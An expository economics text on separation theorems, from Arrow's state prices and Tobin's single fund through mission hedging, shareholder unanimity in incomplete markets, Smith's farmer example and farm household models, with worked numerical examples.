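A difference between men and women suggests that limited credit isn't the full explanation. On average, the Sri Lankan grants did not raise profits in women's firms. De Mel and colleagues predicted returns below the market interest rate for about 60% of the women and just over 20% of the men, so many of the women would have lost money by borrowing to expand. In a similar experiment in Ghana, described by CEPR, a network of research economists, women's firms gained from grants of equipment but not from grants of cash. If a shortage of money were all that held these firms back, cash should have worked as well as equipment. The owners may have had more pressing uses for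 the cash at home, in which case their investment would depend on what the household needed or wanted. Pressure from relatives or trouble with saving could also explain the result.

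## Risk and complete markets, 1953 to 2022

Fisher thought that owners who judged a mine's risks differently would value the mine differently, but he never put that part of his theory into equations. The American economist Kenneth Arrow found a way to do so in a paper he presented in Paris in 1952 and published in French the next year. In Arrow's model, people trade money they would receive in one circumstance for money they would receive in another, much as Fisher's landowner trades this year's money for next year's.

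In *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing*, the English version of the paper, Arrow (1964) imagined one security for every circumstance that might arise. Each security pays one unit of money if its circumstance occurs and nothing otherwise, and its price is called a state price. Any ordinary share or bond is a bundle of these securities. Arrow proved that trading these securities can produce any efficient sharing of risk among people who dislike risk, even if they disagree about the odds.

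Because Arrow's securities pay in money, they also reduce the number of markets people need. With 10 circumstances and 1,000 goods, people would need 10,000 markets to buy every good in advance for every circumstance. With Arrow's securities they need only 1,010 (10 for the securities and 1,000 for the goods), because they can wait to see what happens and then buy the goods they want.

Arrow left production out, remarking that it would not be difficult to add. The economist Gérard Debreu included it in *Economics under uncertainty* (1983). He defined a good partly by the event on which its delivery depends, so wheat after a wet summer and wheat after a dry one are different goods. The existing theory of markets then applies to risky production without any change of form or reference to probability. Debreu conceded that nobody trades such goods.

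Hirshleifer's 1965 article restates Fisher's theory of investment and then applies Arrow's approach to it. Drèze and Modigliani (1972), in *Consumption decisions under uncertainty*, also began with Fisher's consumer. They asked when people can decide how much to save separately from how to invest their savings, both with and without perfect markets for risk. Smith says the extension of the separation theorem to risk began with Arrow's paper and Debreu's 1959 book, and that Hirshleifer, Drèze and Modigliani developed it more fully. The manager's rule hardly changes: choose the project with the highest market value, which is the price of a set of securities that would pay exactly what the project pays.

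### A boom and a slump

Suppose next year will bring either a boom or a slump. A dollar payable only in a boom costs 40 cents today, and a dollar payable only in a slump costs 50 cents. Buying both guarantees a dollar for 90 cents, so the interest rate is about 11%. A company can carry out one of two projects, each costing $100.

| | Pays in a boom | Pays in a slump | Market value today | Value minus cost |
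|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | $160 | $90 | 0.40 × 160 + 0.50 × 90 = $109 | $9 |
| Project B | $90 | $140 | 0.40 × 90 + 0.50 × 140 = $106 | $6 |

The company should choose A, and all its owners should agree. This includes an owner who thinks there is an 80% chance of a slump, even though by her odds B pays $130 on average and A only $104. Suppose she owns the whole company and it chooses A. She can sell $70 of the boom money for $28 and spend $25 of that on $50 of slump money. She will then get $90 in a boom or $140 in a slump, the same as B would have paid, and she has an extra $3 today. An owner with 1% of the shares can do the same on a smaller scale.

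Fisher's landowner used the same method to turn the mine's income into a larger copy of the forest's. The algebra is also much the same. An owner who starts with wealth *w* and pays for project A can afford any consumption that satisfies

*c*₀ + 0.40 *c*(boom) + 0.50 *c*(slump) = *w* − 100 + 109

The right side doesn't include the owner's preferences or opinion of the odds. The project affects it only through its $100 cost and $109 market value, so a manager who knows the state prices doesn't have to ask the owners what they prefer or what they think the odds are.

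Fisher left each owner to make an allowance for caution, but state prices already include one. Even if a boom and a slump are equally likely, a dollar to be paid only in a slump can cost more than one to be paid only in a boom, because money is scarcer in a slump. *Arbitrage, State Prices and Portfolio Theory* (Dybvig and Ross, 2003) measures this scarcity by dividing each state's price by its probability.

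Nobody quotes a price for slump dollars, but a manager may be able to work one out from the prices of other securities. Suppose a bond costs $90 and pays $100 in either a boom or a slump, while a share costs $85 and pays $150 in a boom and $50 in a slump. Someone who buys one and a half bonds and sells one borrowed share has nothing in a boom and $100 in a slump. The bonds cost $135 and the share brings in $85, so the $100 of slump money costs $50. Buying one share and selling half a borrowed bond gives $100 of boom money for $40. Dybvig and Ross explain that markets can be complete even if nobody sells Arrow's securities directly, as long as people can build every pattern of payments in this way. To do so, they need as many suitable securities as there are circumstances, whether that is two or thousands.

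The owners do have to agree about what each project will pay in each circumstance. Merton pointed out that this is a real restriction on their beliefs, since it requires them to agree on what each firm's technology can do. If one owner thinks A will pay only $140 in a boom, A is worth $101 to that owner, who will prefer B. State prices resolve disagreements about the economy, but not about what each project can produce. The pessimist may also want B if nobody will sell slump dollars, because she then can't make her swap.

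### One project, several portfolios

The owners agree only on the choice of project. Suppose three people each own a company like this one outright, have already paid for the project, and plan to spend everything next year. The optimist thinks a boom has a 60% chance, and the pessimist thinks it has a 30% chance. Both have the logarithmic preferences of the earlier two-owner example, so each spends a share of wealth on boom money equal to the chance they assign to a boom. The third owner is extremely cautious and wants the same amount whatever happens.

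| | Holds after project A | Holds after project B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | $164 in a boom, $87 in a slump | $159 in a boom, $85 in a slump |
| Pessimist | $82 in a boom, $153 in a slump | $80 in a boom, $148 in a slump |
| Cautious owner | $121 either way | $118 either way |

Project A gives every owner more money in both circumstances, so it is a preference-independent investment. But the three portfolios all cost $109 and are very different, and a manager choosing one for an owner would need to know that owner's beliefs and attitude to risk.

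The choice of portfolio can matter more than the choice of project. If a manager gave the pessimist the optimist's portfolio, that would be as bad for her, judged by her own odds and preferences, as losing about 17% of her wealth. Choosing project B would cost her less than 3%. An owner who can trade will undo a bad portfolio. A child whose account is locked until adulthood can't, and neither could someone whose AI proxy held assets for decades before asking what the assets were for.

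### Tobin's single fund

A manager might still be able to choose part of the portfolio without asking about the client's preferences. In 1958 the American economist James Tobin, building on Harry Markowitz's work, studied investors who care only about the average return on their portfolio and its variance, a measure of how widely the return can vary. If these investors agree on the odds of different returns and can all borrow and lend at one safe rate, they can all hold the same fund of risky securities and differ only in how much of it they hold.

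Suppose the safe rate is 2% and the best fund has an average return of 8%, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20%. The fund earns 6 points more than the safe rate for 20 points of risk, or 0.3 per point. Mixing the fund with safe lending, or borrowing to buy more of it, changes the extra return and the risk in the same proportion. Every investor therefore wants the fund with the highest ratio. A nervous investor with $100 might put $30 in it and lend the rest, for an average return of 3.8% and a standard deviation of 6%. A bold one might borrow $50 and put in $150, for an average return of 11% and a standard deviation of 30%. If the fund holds $3 of one company's stock for every $2 of another's, both investors do too.

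If everyone holds the same risky fund, it must contain every risky security in proportion to its market value, because somebody must own each share. Merton noted that anyone can build this fund from market prices, without knowing investors' preferences or their views about the odds. Buffett's instructions for his wife's inheritance have a similar form, with 90% in shares and 10% in bonds, and only that split should depend on the person.

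Economists call this result two-fund separation, counting the safe asset as the other fund. It holds under much narrower conditions than Fisher's theorem. One way to justify it is to assume that the returns on all securities follow a joint normal distribution, so that a cautious investor needs to know only the average and variance of a portfolio's return. The other way is to restrict preferences. In 1970 the economists David Cass and Joseph Stiglitz studied which preferences would lead investors to share a fund whatever the pattern of returns.

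Their answer concerns risk tolerance, which is the inverse of the usual measure of how strongly an investor dislikes risk. Investor *i*'s risk tolerance at wealth *W* must have the form

*a*ᵢ + *bW*

The number *a* can vary from person to person, but *b* must be the same for everyone, so an extra dollar of wealth must raise everyone's risk tolerance by the same amount. On Merton's reading, investors must have virtually the same preferences and agree on the odds, so they can differ significantly only in wealth.

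An example shows how easily the shared fund disappears. Suppose three circumstances, bad, middling and good, are equally likely and have state prices of 56, 28 and 14 cents. Two investors have $84 each, one with logarithmic preferences and the other twice as averse to risk.

| | Bad | Middling | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic investor | $50 | $100 | $200 |
| More cautious investor | $68 | $96 | $136 |

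If the cautious investor held a mixture of the logarithmic investor's fund and safe bonds, the step from bad to middling would be half as large as the step from middling to good. The cautious investor wants steps of about $28 and $40, which no such mixture provides. The two investors therefore need different funds, even though they differ only in how much they dislike risk.

Allowing several funds instead of one doesn't help much. In a passage Merton quotes, Cass and Stiglitz concluded that the restrictive condition was "the requirement that there be any mutual funds". Merton called their analysis "essentially a negative report" on this approach.

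Restricting returns may be more realistic. Merton cites stock market studies that rarely found more than two or three significant common influences on share prices. If so, a handful of funds might serve most investors fairly well. He also thought agreement on the odds was more plausible than it sounds, because people who hire a fund manager may adopt the manager's estimates. Someone still has to decide how much of each fund a person should hold.

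### What the money is for

Tobin's investors care about how much money they end up with, and none of them needs it more in one circumstance than in another. Suppose instead that two charities each have $109 to invest at the boom and slump prices. They are equally cautious and agree that a boom and a slump are equally likely. One trains unemployed people, and a given sum does twice as much good there in a slump as in a boom. The other buys open land before developers do, and a given sum does twice as much good there in a boom as in a slump. With logarithmic preferences weighted in this way, the training charity should arrange to have $91 in a boom and $145 in a slump, while the land charity should arrange to have $182 in a boom and $73 in a slump. Each charity would still want a company it owned to choose project A.

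The economist Brigitte Roth Tran built a model of this kind for charitable foundations and calls the resulting strategy mission hedging. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, considers a foundation that wants to reduce some harmful activity. The foundation invests its endowment, *a*₀. Then a shock changes both the level of the activity and the returns on investments, and the foundation spends what it has on reducing the harm. If it moves a little of its portfolio from asset *k* to asset *j*, its expected utility changes at the rate

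*a*₀ × E[*U*′] × E[*r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ] + *a*₀ × Cov(*U*′, *r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ)

Here *U*′ is the value to the foundation of one more dollar, *r* is an asset's return, E is an average over all possible outcomes, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The first term is larger for assets with higher average returns, and the second is larger for assets that pay more when the foundation needs money more.

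Suppose a charity has $100,000 to invest before spending it on helping smokers quit, and smoking is equally likely to rise or fall. If smoking rises, every $1,000 will help three people quit, and if it falls, only one. An index fund returns 6% either way. Tobacco shares return 20% if smoking rises and lose 10% if it falls, for an average of 5%. With the index fund, the charity helps 318 people if smoking rises and 106 if it falls, an average of 212. With tobacco shares, it helps 360 or 90, an average of 225. Multiplying the average amount of money, $105,000, by the average of two people helped per $1,000 gives only 210. The other 15 come from having more money when each dollar helps more people.

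The argument holds only if an extra dollar is worth more when the harmful activity is worse. Roth Tran gives two reasons why it might be. The harm may grow faster as the activity spreads, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. Or the remedy may work in proportion to the problem, as when an advertising campaign persuades a fixed share of smokers to quit. Hirshleifer applied a similar idea to public finance in 1966, arguing that governments evaluating projects should allow for money being worth more in some circumstances than in others.

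Foundations don't generally invest this way. Some donors object to owning tobacco shares on any terms, and Roth Tran extended the model to allow for such objections and their effect on fundraising. She found little consensus on how large the effects are and concluded that each foundation would have to judge its own case. She told the American Economic Association (2019) that the strategy was "a specific strategy for specific foundations." A charity that fights climate change might have a reason to buy oil shares, but a university with broad goals would not.

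### Donors concerned about AI progress

Some donors who fund AI safety research have considered buying shares in AI companies. If AI advances faster than expected, safety research may become more urgent, and the shares may rise and provide more money for it. In Arrow's complete markets, these donors could buy dollars payable only if AI progress is fast. Dickens (2022), in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, considered asking a bank to write such a contract but decided it would probably cost too much, which leaves imperfect substitutes such as shares.

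Dickens modeled a donor with half their money in a well-diversified portfolio and half in a risky asset they have held for a long time, such as shares in one company. The donor can sell a little of the risky asset to buy either more of the diversified portfolio or some AI shares. In the main version of the model, the value of a dollar rises in proportion to AI progress. Dickens assumed AI shares would return 7% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 25%. For the diversified portfolio, he tried a global mix of stocks and bonds returning 5%, with a standard deviation of 9%, and a more specialized stock-picking strategy returning 9%, with a standard deviation of 13%. He assumed the donor could borrow at 2% to buy more of either.

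The answer then depends mainly on how unpredictable AI progress is and how closely AI shares follow it. Dickens had no direct measure of either. He estimated the unpredictability from the revenue of whole industries, scores on AI benchmarks, and forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, which gave standard deviations from about 4% to 20% a year. To estimate how closely shares follow progress, he used correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Across American industries, share returns had a correlation of only about 0.2 with revenue. An index of chip makers had a correlation of 0.17 with benchmark scores, barely higher than the S&P 500's 0.15. Dickens thought a simple hedge might reach 0.3 at best and took 0.5 as an upper limit for a more sophisticated one.

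AI shares were a better purchase than the global portfolio if progress had a standard deviation of 20% and the correlation was at least 0.25. The minimum correlation rose to 0.3 at a standard deviation of 15%, and to 0.5 at 10%. Below 10%, no plausible correlation was high enough. AI shares were worse than the specialized strategy even on optimistic assumptions. Dickens estimated a 70% chance that these donors should not move money into a hedge.

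He argues that this is because most donors borrow too little, so they gain more from a larger diversified portfolio than from a hedge. He contrasts them with a bakery that has a 10% profit margin and whose only cost is wheat. A 5% rise in the price of wheat cuts the bakery's profit by about half, so it badly needs a hedge. If AI progress is 5% faster than expected, a donor's dollars become only slightly more valuable.

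The result depends on its assumptions. Dickens himself wrote that donors who can't borrow should probably buy the hedge, and he admitted that he had "basically made up" the formulas for the value of money. In an alternative version, donations have a diminishing chance of solving the safety problem, and wealth grows until transformative AI arrives, so faster progress leaves less time for it to grow. Dickens found no reasonable numbers that favored hedging in that version. He also didn't try to estimate how well funds specializing in AI shares followed AI progress, because all but one of them were less than four years old in 2022.

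Another essay from that year, *When to diversify?* (2022), used Dickens's research but reached a more favorable conclusion, that a donor focused on AI risk might plausibly hold 20% of a portfolio in AI stocks. It also points out that a donor's best portfolio depends on what other donors to the same causes own. If those donors have much of their money in one risky company and it fails, the causes lose funding and each remaining dollar does more good. A donor should therefore avoid that company's shares, even if they look like a good investment. The essay appeared shortly after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and it uses FTX as an example.

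All these calculations assume that the cause is known. In the discussion of *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, one contributor noted that a hedger gives up the flexibility to change causes later, and suggested that donors who want to keep that flexibility should maximize expected financial returns. But this ignores the second term in Roth Tran's equation, which is safe only if the value of another dollar is unrelated to how the investments perform. A portfolio that rises in booms and falls in slumps would suit the land charity but not the training charity, so a manager who doesn't yet know which of them the money is for can't tell whether to buy it.

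## Incomplete markets and owners who disagree, 1967 to 2026

The company in the last section should choose project A because a boom dollar costs 40 cents and a slump dollar costs 50 cents. Now suppose nobody sells either kind of dollar. The owners can still trade a safe bond at 90 cents for each dollar it pays next year, but their family company's shares seldom change hands. One owner is a builder who will lose work in a slump, and another is a teacher whose salary is the same either way.

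The builder would give up 30 cents today for an extra boom dollar and 60 cents for an extra slump dollar. The teacher would give up 45 cents for either. Economists call these private values shadow prices. Each owner's two values add up to 90 cents, the price of a bond that pays a sure dollar, because anyone who valued a sure dollar at more than that would keep buying bonds until their value fell to 90 cents. But the two owners can't trade boom dollars, so their values for a boom dollar can stay different.

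| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Pays in a boom | $160 | $90 |
| Pays in a slump | $90 | $140 |
| Worth to the builder | $102 | **$111** |
| Worth to the teacher | **$112.50** | $103.50 |

Each project costs $100, so both owners would gain from either one, but the builder wants B and the teacher wants A. (Shadow prices measure small changes, so the example assumes that each owner's stake is small next to their other wealth.)

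The manager can't settle the matter by looking up which project has the higher market value. Any two state prices that add up to 90 cents fit the bond's price, so A could be worth anything from $81 to $144 and B anything from $81 to $126. Zierhut and Hara (2025) explain in *Shareholder Unanimity*, a survey of fifty years of work on this problem, that market prices determine a plan's value only if existing securities can reproduce its payments. Otherwise "maximize market value" has no single meaning.

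### When existing securities are enough

The American economist Peter Diamond found an exception in 1967, for companies that can choose how much to produce but not which risks to take. Suppose the company can carry out project A on any scale and has no project B. Two copies of A pay $320 in a boom and $180 in a slump. If the shares trade freely and the payments from one copy sell for $109, every owner can see that another copy is worth $109 without knowing what a dollar in a boom is worth. They all want the company to expand until another copy costs $109. A farm might fit this description if bad weather cuts the harvest on every acre by the same proportion.

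In 1974 Steinar Ekern and Robert Wilson extended the result to companies that can choose among different risks. Their condition, called spanning, is that for each plan open to the company, some mix of the securities already traded, including the company's own shares, reproduces the plan's payments.

The builder and the teacher would meet this condition if they could trade the company's shares freely. Suppose the company has chosen A and all its shares together sell for $109. An investor could buy bonds that will pay $204 and sell borrowed shares in five-sevenths of the company. This package would leave the investor with $90 in a boom and $140 in a slump, which is what B would pay. It costs $106, so B is worth $106 to everyone and A is the better project. Trading shares and bonds would also make the builder's and the teacher's shadow prices equal, at 40 cents for a boom and 50 cents for a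 slump.

If a strike at the company's plant were a third possibility, with its own effect on each project, the owners would need another security. The company could also end the spanning itself by switching to a project that paid $115 in both a boom and a slump. Its shares would then be just another bond, and the owners would again be unable to swap boom money for slump money.

Bottazzi, Páscoa and Ramírez, in *Short Sales and Shareholders' Unanimity*, object that a company that meets the spanning condition can never offer investors anything new. They also point out that if a company can throw away part of its output, the condition can hold only when markets are already complete. A company that can discard a dollar of its output in a boom has two plans that differ only by that dollar. If existing securities reproduce both plans, buying one package of securities and selling the other pays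 a dollar in a boom and nothing otherwise. The same argument applies to every other circumstance.

Ekern and Wilson's owners judge the plan after all trading has ended. Owners who judge it beforehand must also consider that a change of plan may alter the prices of securities they intend to buy. Roy Radner argued in 1974 that spanning would lead to agreement at this stage too. In 1977 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that he had tacitly assumed the company's choice would leave those prices unchanged. Zierhut and Hara credit Harry DeAngelo with noticing, in 1981, a case in which the original owners do agree. In this case, other securities can reproduce all the company's plans without using its own shares, and doubling the company's inputs doubles its output.

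### Weighing the owners' values

Where spanning fails, a manager might still try to maximize the share price. Bejan (2008), in *Production and financial decisions under uncertainty*, gives an example in which this is the worst possible choice. Two people each own half of the only firm in their economy. Each has one unit of goods this year, and next year they will have only what the firm produces. The less the firm invests, the scarcer and more expensive next year's goods become. Its market value, net of investment, is therefore highest when it invests nothing, which leaves both owners with nothing to live on next year.

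One of Bejan's owners would like the firm to invest two-thirds of a unit and produce 0.47 units in one circumstance and 0.67 in the other. The other owner would like the two outputs swapped. Both would prefer either of these plans to the one with the highest market value. This is partly because the firm is a monopoly and can make goods scarce by producing less, which a small firm could not do.

The Belgian economist Jacques Drèze proposed a different rule in 1974. The manager averages the owners' shadow prices, weighting each owner by the share they hold once trading has ended, and chooses the plan that is worth most at those averages. In the family company, everything depends on who holds more than half:

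| Builder's share | Teacher's share | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | $106.20 | **$108.00** |
| 50% | 50% | $107.25 | $107.25 |
| 40% | 60% | **$108.30** | $106.50 |

The rule allows for owners paying each other to accept a plan, so its choice can differ from a majority vote. If the builder holds 60%, switching from A to B is worth $5.40 to the builder and costs the teacher $3.60. The builder could pay the teacher $4.50, and both would be 90 cents better off. If the teacher instead valued A at $20 more than B, the switch would cost the teacher $8, and the rule would choose A despite the builder's majority. Zierhut and Hara show that, for a given amount of investment, Drèze's rule always leads to a plan where the final owners can't all do better by switching plans and compensating each other.

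Without those payments, the teacher loses $3.60. The manager also has to find out everyone's shadow prices, and owners who expect compensation have a reason to exaggerate. The rule ignores anyone who has sold their shares, and Bejan cites a case in which it selects the plan that gives the original owners the least. Zierhut and Hara note that in some economies no set of prices and plans satisfies the rule, because a change of plan can change what people can trade.

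Grossman and Oliver Hart proposed in 1979 weighting people by the shares they held at the start. Suppose the builder starts with 60% of the family company and sells 20% of the company to the teacher in a single private deal. Drèze's rule now favors A because the teacher ends up with 60%, while Grossman and Hart's favors B because the builder started with 60%.

Original owners care about the price they will get for their shares, so this rule needs an assumption about the price they expect. Grossman and Hart assumed that each owner expects the market to value the company as that owner does. If the company chooses B, the builder expects it to be worth $111 and the teacher expects $103.50. They can't both be right, so a manager who averages their expectations uses at least one mistaken estimate. Zierhut and Hara describe an example by Egbert and Hildegard Dierker in which all the original owners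 would gain from abandoning the plan the rule selects, if they made suitable payments to one another.

Bejan's own proposal is to add the firm's market value to whatever its controlling owners gain from trading in the financial markets. This sum includes the value of using the firm's shares as insurance, and it requires those owners to predict correctly how each plan would change prices. Zierhut and Hara object that the sum is clearly defined only if each plan leads to a single set of market prices, which economists can guarantee for only a few kinds of preferences.

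### Later attempts to restore agreement

Hart (1979), in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies*, found that even in incomplete markets, owners will want their firm to maximize its market value if every firm is negligible relative to the economy. He conceded, in a passage quoted by Zierhut and Hara, that owners may still disagree about which plan would do so. The builder could still argue for B and the teacher for A, even if both want the highest share price.

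Carceles-Poveda and Coen-Pirani (2009), in *Shareholders' Unanimity with Incomplete Markets*, studied households that own shares in firms and face risks they can't fully insure. The shareholders agree on how much a firm should invest if doubling its inputs doubles its output and none of them has reached a borrowing limit. They disagree if some of them have reached the limit.

Bottazzi and colleagues looked at investors who sell shares short. Someone whose income rises and falls with a company's fortunes may want to sell its shares short as insurance, and the company's choice of plan affects how well that insurance works. Earlier models let people sell shares they didn't have, so short sellers got this benefit without paying the owners for it. In practice, they have to borrow the shares and pay a lending fee. Once the model includes the fee, the owners all favor the plan with the highest present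 value, provided the firm has no influence over its share price or the fee, meaning that nobody would buy its shares at a slightly higher price or borrow them at a slightly higher fee. The result covers many more kinds of firm than spanning does, but it requires investors to have an equally good substitute for the firm's shares.

Owners may also agree because they have similar preferences. If investors like those in Tobin's model can trade a safe bond, and if traded securities can reproduce their other income, they share the economy's risks so well that their shadow prices are equal even without additional markets. After trading, they therefore all support the plan with the highest value.

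Zierhut and Hara conclude that the more imperfect the market, the weaker the kind of agreement owners can reach. They also find little research on firms that outlive their owners.

### Smith's theorem

Many projects fall between the two extremes because their owners can hedge only part of the risk. Smith's 1996 theorem covers what he calls partially complete markets, in which people can trade some risks freely (the market risks) and can't trade others at all (the private risks). His example is a farmer trying a new seed. A futures contract protects the farmer against a fall in the crop's price, but no security pays out if the farmer's own field yields badly.

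Planting costs $130 today. Next year the farmer gets an early sign of how well the seed is working. The sign has a 70% chance of being good, and the farmer pays another $5 if it is good or $3 if it is bad. The year after that, the farmer sells the harvest at either $15 or $10 a bushel. After a good sign, the yield will be 17 or 12 bushels if the price is high and 16 or 11 if it is low. After a bad sign, it will be between 10 and 14. The interest rate is 4%, and the futures contract fixes a price of $13.

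The farmer's preferences have a special form. The utility of consuming *c* in any year is proportional to

−exp(−*c* / *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the farmer's risk tolerance, which is $40. Someone with this tolerance would be roughly indifferent to an even bet to win $40 or lose $20. Economists call this exponential utility. It implies that people are equally cautious about a given bet however rich they are.

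The valuation treats the two kinds of risk differently. For a private risk, the manager works out the sure amount that the farmer would accept in its place:

sure amount = −*R* ln E[exp(−*x* / *R*)]

Here *x* is the uncertain payment, E is an average as before, and *R* is the farmer's tolerance for risks that are resolved at that date. After a good sign and a high price, the harvest brings in $255 with 43% probability and $180 otherwise. The average is $212, but the farmer would accept a sure $198 instead. If the price is low, the sure amount is $129.

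For a market risk, the manager uses market prices. A contract price of $13 implies weights of 60% on the high price and 40% on the low one, because 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13. Applying these weights to $198 and $129, discounting for one year at 4% and subtracting the $5 gives a crop value of about $159 after a good sign. The same steps give $137 after a bad one.

The remaining uncertainty is about the sign, which the farmer will learn a year before the harvest. The farmer can then spread the gain or loss over two years' consumption, which raises the tolerance *R* for this risk to 40 + 40/1.04, or about $78. The sure amount is $151. Discounting this to today and subtracting the $130 planting cost leaves $15.66, so the farmer should plant the crop.

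The manager has to know the farmer's risk tolerance and beliefs about the yield and the early sign, but not how impatient or wealthy the farmer is or what the farmer thinks will happen to the crop price. The farmer in the example thinks the high price has a 47% chance, less than the market's 60%. This affects how the farmer trades but not whether the farmer should plant. After a good sign, the farmer should sell 13.9 futures contracts to protect the crop and another 4.2 to bet on a low price. A manager could calculate the 13.9 without knowing the farmer's opinion of prices.

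Impatience doesn't matter because the farmer can borrow or lend to consume earlier or later, as in Fisher's theorem, without becoming more or less cautious. With most other preferences, borrowing or lending would change the farmer's caution. If people took bigger risks when they had more to spend, the farmer's caution about the harvest would depend on how much money was kept for that year, and so on impatience and the results of any bets on the price. Smith proved that, in general, no other attitude to risk gives the full separation. He also showed how to set upper and lower limits on a project's value if the owner's risk tolerance varies within a known range.

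His model also allows consumption to be negative. After a good sign and a high price, a poor yield leaves the farmer about $14 short of the consumption planned for that year. A farmer who had planned to consume only $10 would have to consume minus $4. If the model required consumption to be at least zero, the farmer would have to keep extra money in case this happened, and so couldn't choose investments without knowing the details of the crop. The crop would no longer be equivalent to a single sum of money today, and its value might depend on what the farmer thinks about prices. Impatience would also matter again, because an impatient farmer plans to consume little in the last year and is more likely to run out. In complete markets the requirement would cause no problem, since the farmer could hedge the poor yield exactly.

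Consumption cannot be negative, so a realistic model has to include that constraint. Smith's separation is therefore most reliable for owners whose private risks are small compared with what they have to live on.

The theorem extends to partners who share a project. If each takes a part of the unhedged risk in proportion to their risk tolerance, they will all support the decisions of a manager who adds their tolerances together and takes a weighted average of their beliefs about private risks. The same method gives these values for the crop if everyone has the farmer's beliefs about the yield:

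| Owner | Combined risk tolerance | Value of the crop |
|---|---|---|
| One very cautious farmer | $5 | −$1 |
| Smith's farmer | $40 | $16 |
| Two partners like Smith's farmer | $80 | $20 |
| A company with a great many owners | Almost unlimited | $26 |

The very cautious farmer shouldn't plant. Smith thought a large company couldn't practically ask all its shareholders about their beliefs and risk tolerances, and suggested that it didn't need to. Their combined risk tolerance is so large that the manager can ignore caution about private risks in all but the biggest investments, and most shareholders would defer to the manager's estimates anyway. The manager would still use market prices for market risks.

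### Firms whose owners have too much at stake

This argument assumes that each decision-maker bears only a little of the company's risk, but many bear more. Panousi and Papanikolaou (2012), in *Investment, Idiosyncratic Risk, and Ownership*, studied listed American companies whose managers own part of the firm. Managers aren't allowed to bet against their own company's shares, so they can't hedge the risks specific to it.

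Their model resembles the earlier two-owner example, in which an investment of *I* produced 22√*I* next year at an interest rate of 10%. Suppose that 22 is now only the average of an uncertain number *μ*, with a standard deviation *σ* of 10. The manager owns a fraction *λ* of the firm and has exponential utility, with *A* standing for one divided by the risk tolerance. Writing *R* here for one plus the interest rate, the manager's choice satisfies

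√*I* = E[*μ*] / (2*R* + *λAσ*²)

Shareholders who own a little of everything want the firm to invest $100, as before. A manager with a risk tolerance of $100 and 1% of the shares would invest $99, but one with 55% would invest only $64. The larger the manager's stake, the more the firm's own risk should reduce investment.

To test this, the researchers measured each firm's own risk by how much its share price moved from week to week, after removing the movements of the market and its industry. They checked whether firms invested less in the year after this risk rose, allowing for their size, cash flow, debts, recent share returns and growth prospects. The figures here come from their 2011 draft, which covers 104,646 annual observations from 1970 to 2005. Firms typically invested about 10% of their capital a year, and this share fell by 1 to 1.75 percentage points when their own risk rose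 by one standard deviation.

The fall was concentrated in firms whose managers held large stakes. In the fifth of firms with the largest managerial stakes (a median of 17.4% of the shares), investment fell by 1.5 to 2 points. In the fifth with the smallest stakes (a median of 0.06%), it fell by at most 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. During the 2008–09 financial crisis, firms with high managerial ownership cut investment by 8% of their capital, compared with 2% for firms with more diversified shareholders.

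Firms with large managerial stakes tend to be smaller and may find it harder to raise money, which could also explain the pattern. But Panousi and Papanikolaou still found it when they compared firms that were similar in size, access to finance and competition. They also used the number of a firm's customers as a separate indicator of risk, since a firm with only a few is more exposed if one leaves. Perhaps the best evidence that managers' caution is responsible comes from their pay. Share options let managers profit from a rise in the share price without losing from a fall, so they have less reason to avoid risk. Among firms with similar managerial stakes, risk reduced investment only where pay included little of this protection.

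*Owners’ Portfolio Diversification and Firm Investment* (Lyandres, Marchica and colleagues, 2019) finds that listed firms in Europe invest more when their controlling owner has money in many other places, while private firms tend to invest less. An early draft, *What determines investment and operating strategies of public and private firms* (Lyandres, Marchica and colleagues, 2013), describes more than half a million annual observations from 34 countries between 1999 and 2010. In the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research it has funded, the researchers called the effect in listed firms "economically sizable". The effect in private firms was weaker and only sometimes negative.

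The 2013 draft offers an explanation for the difference. A well-diversified owner is more willing to take risks. A listed firm can raise money cheaply and take those risks by buying equipment. A private firm that can't afford to borrow may take them by producing more with its existing equipment. That raises its spending on stock and materials, so investment in equipment becomes a smaller share of its assets. If so, the borrowing limits of the 1950s debate and the missing markets of the 1970s interact, and a manager who knew about only one of them could get even the direction of the effect wrong.

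The same draft estimates that private firms accounted for almost 72% of investment in fixed assets by Europe's non-financial companies in 2009. It also cites an American study that found about three-quarters of all private equity belonged to people who had at least half their wealth in it. The manager of a widely held company may be able to ignore its owners' circumstances, but the manager of a family firm would have to ask what else the family owns and how well it could bear a loss.

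## Goods that cannot be traded, and tests on farm households, 1986 to 2026

The manager of a family farm may need to know who lives in the house as well as what else the family owns. The same people own the farm, do most of the work and eat part of the harvest, so their needs could affect production in ways that a distant shareholder's can't. But if the family can buy and sell both labor and food at market prices, its needs shouldn't affect how it runs the farm, which makes farm families a good test of separation.

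*Agricultural Household Models* (Singh, Squire and Strauss 1986) collected about a decade of research on such families, much of it from Stanford University and the World Bank. About 70% of workers in low-income countries were in agriculture in 1980, and governments wanted to know how farmers would respond to a change in the price of rice. In the basic model, the family first runs the farm for profit and then decides how much to consume and how much to work. This is Fisher's double choice, with a labor market in place of a loan market.

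### A farm with and without a labor market

Suppose a family has *T* days of time in a season and keeps ℓ of them for rest, cooking, looking after children and anything else that isn't farm work or paid work. The farm uses *L* days of labor, from the family or anyone else, and grows a crop worth *F*(*L*). Anyone can hire workers or find work at a daily wage *w*. The family can then consume

*c* = *F*(*L*) − *wL* + *w*(*T* − ℓ)

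This is the value of the crop, minus the cost of all the labor at the market wage, plus the wage for each day the family works, whether at home or elsewhere. Moving the family's free time to the left side gives

*c* + *w*ℓ = *wT* + [*F*(*L*) − *wL*]

The farm's labor *L* appears only in the brackets, which contain the farm's profit. A family that wants more food and a family that wants more rest both want this profit to be as large as possible. It is largest when one more day of labor adds exactly a day's wage to the crop:

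*F*′(*L*) = *w*

Neither the family's size nor its tastes appear in this condition.

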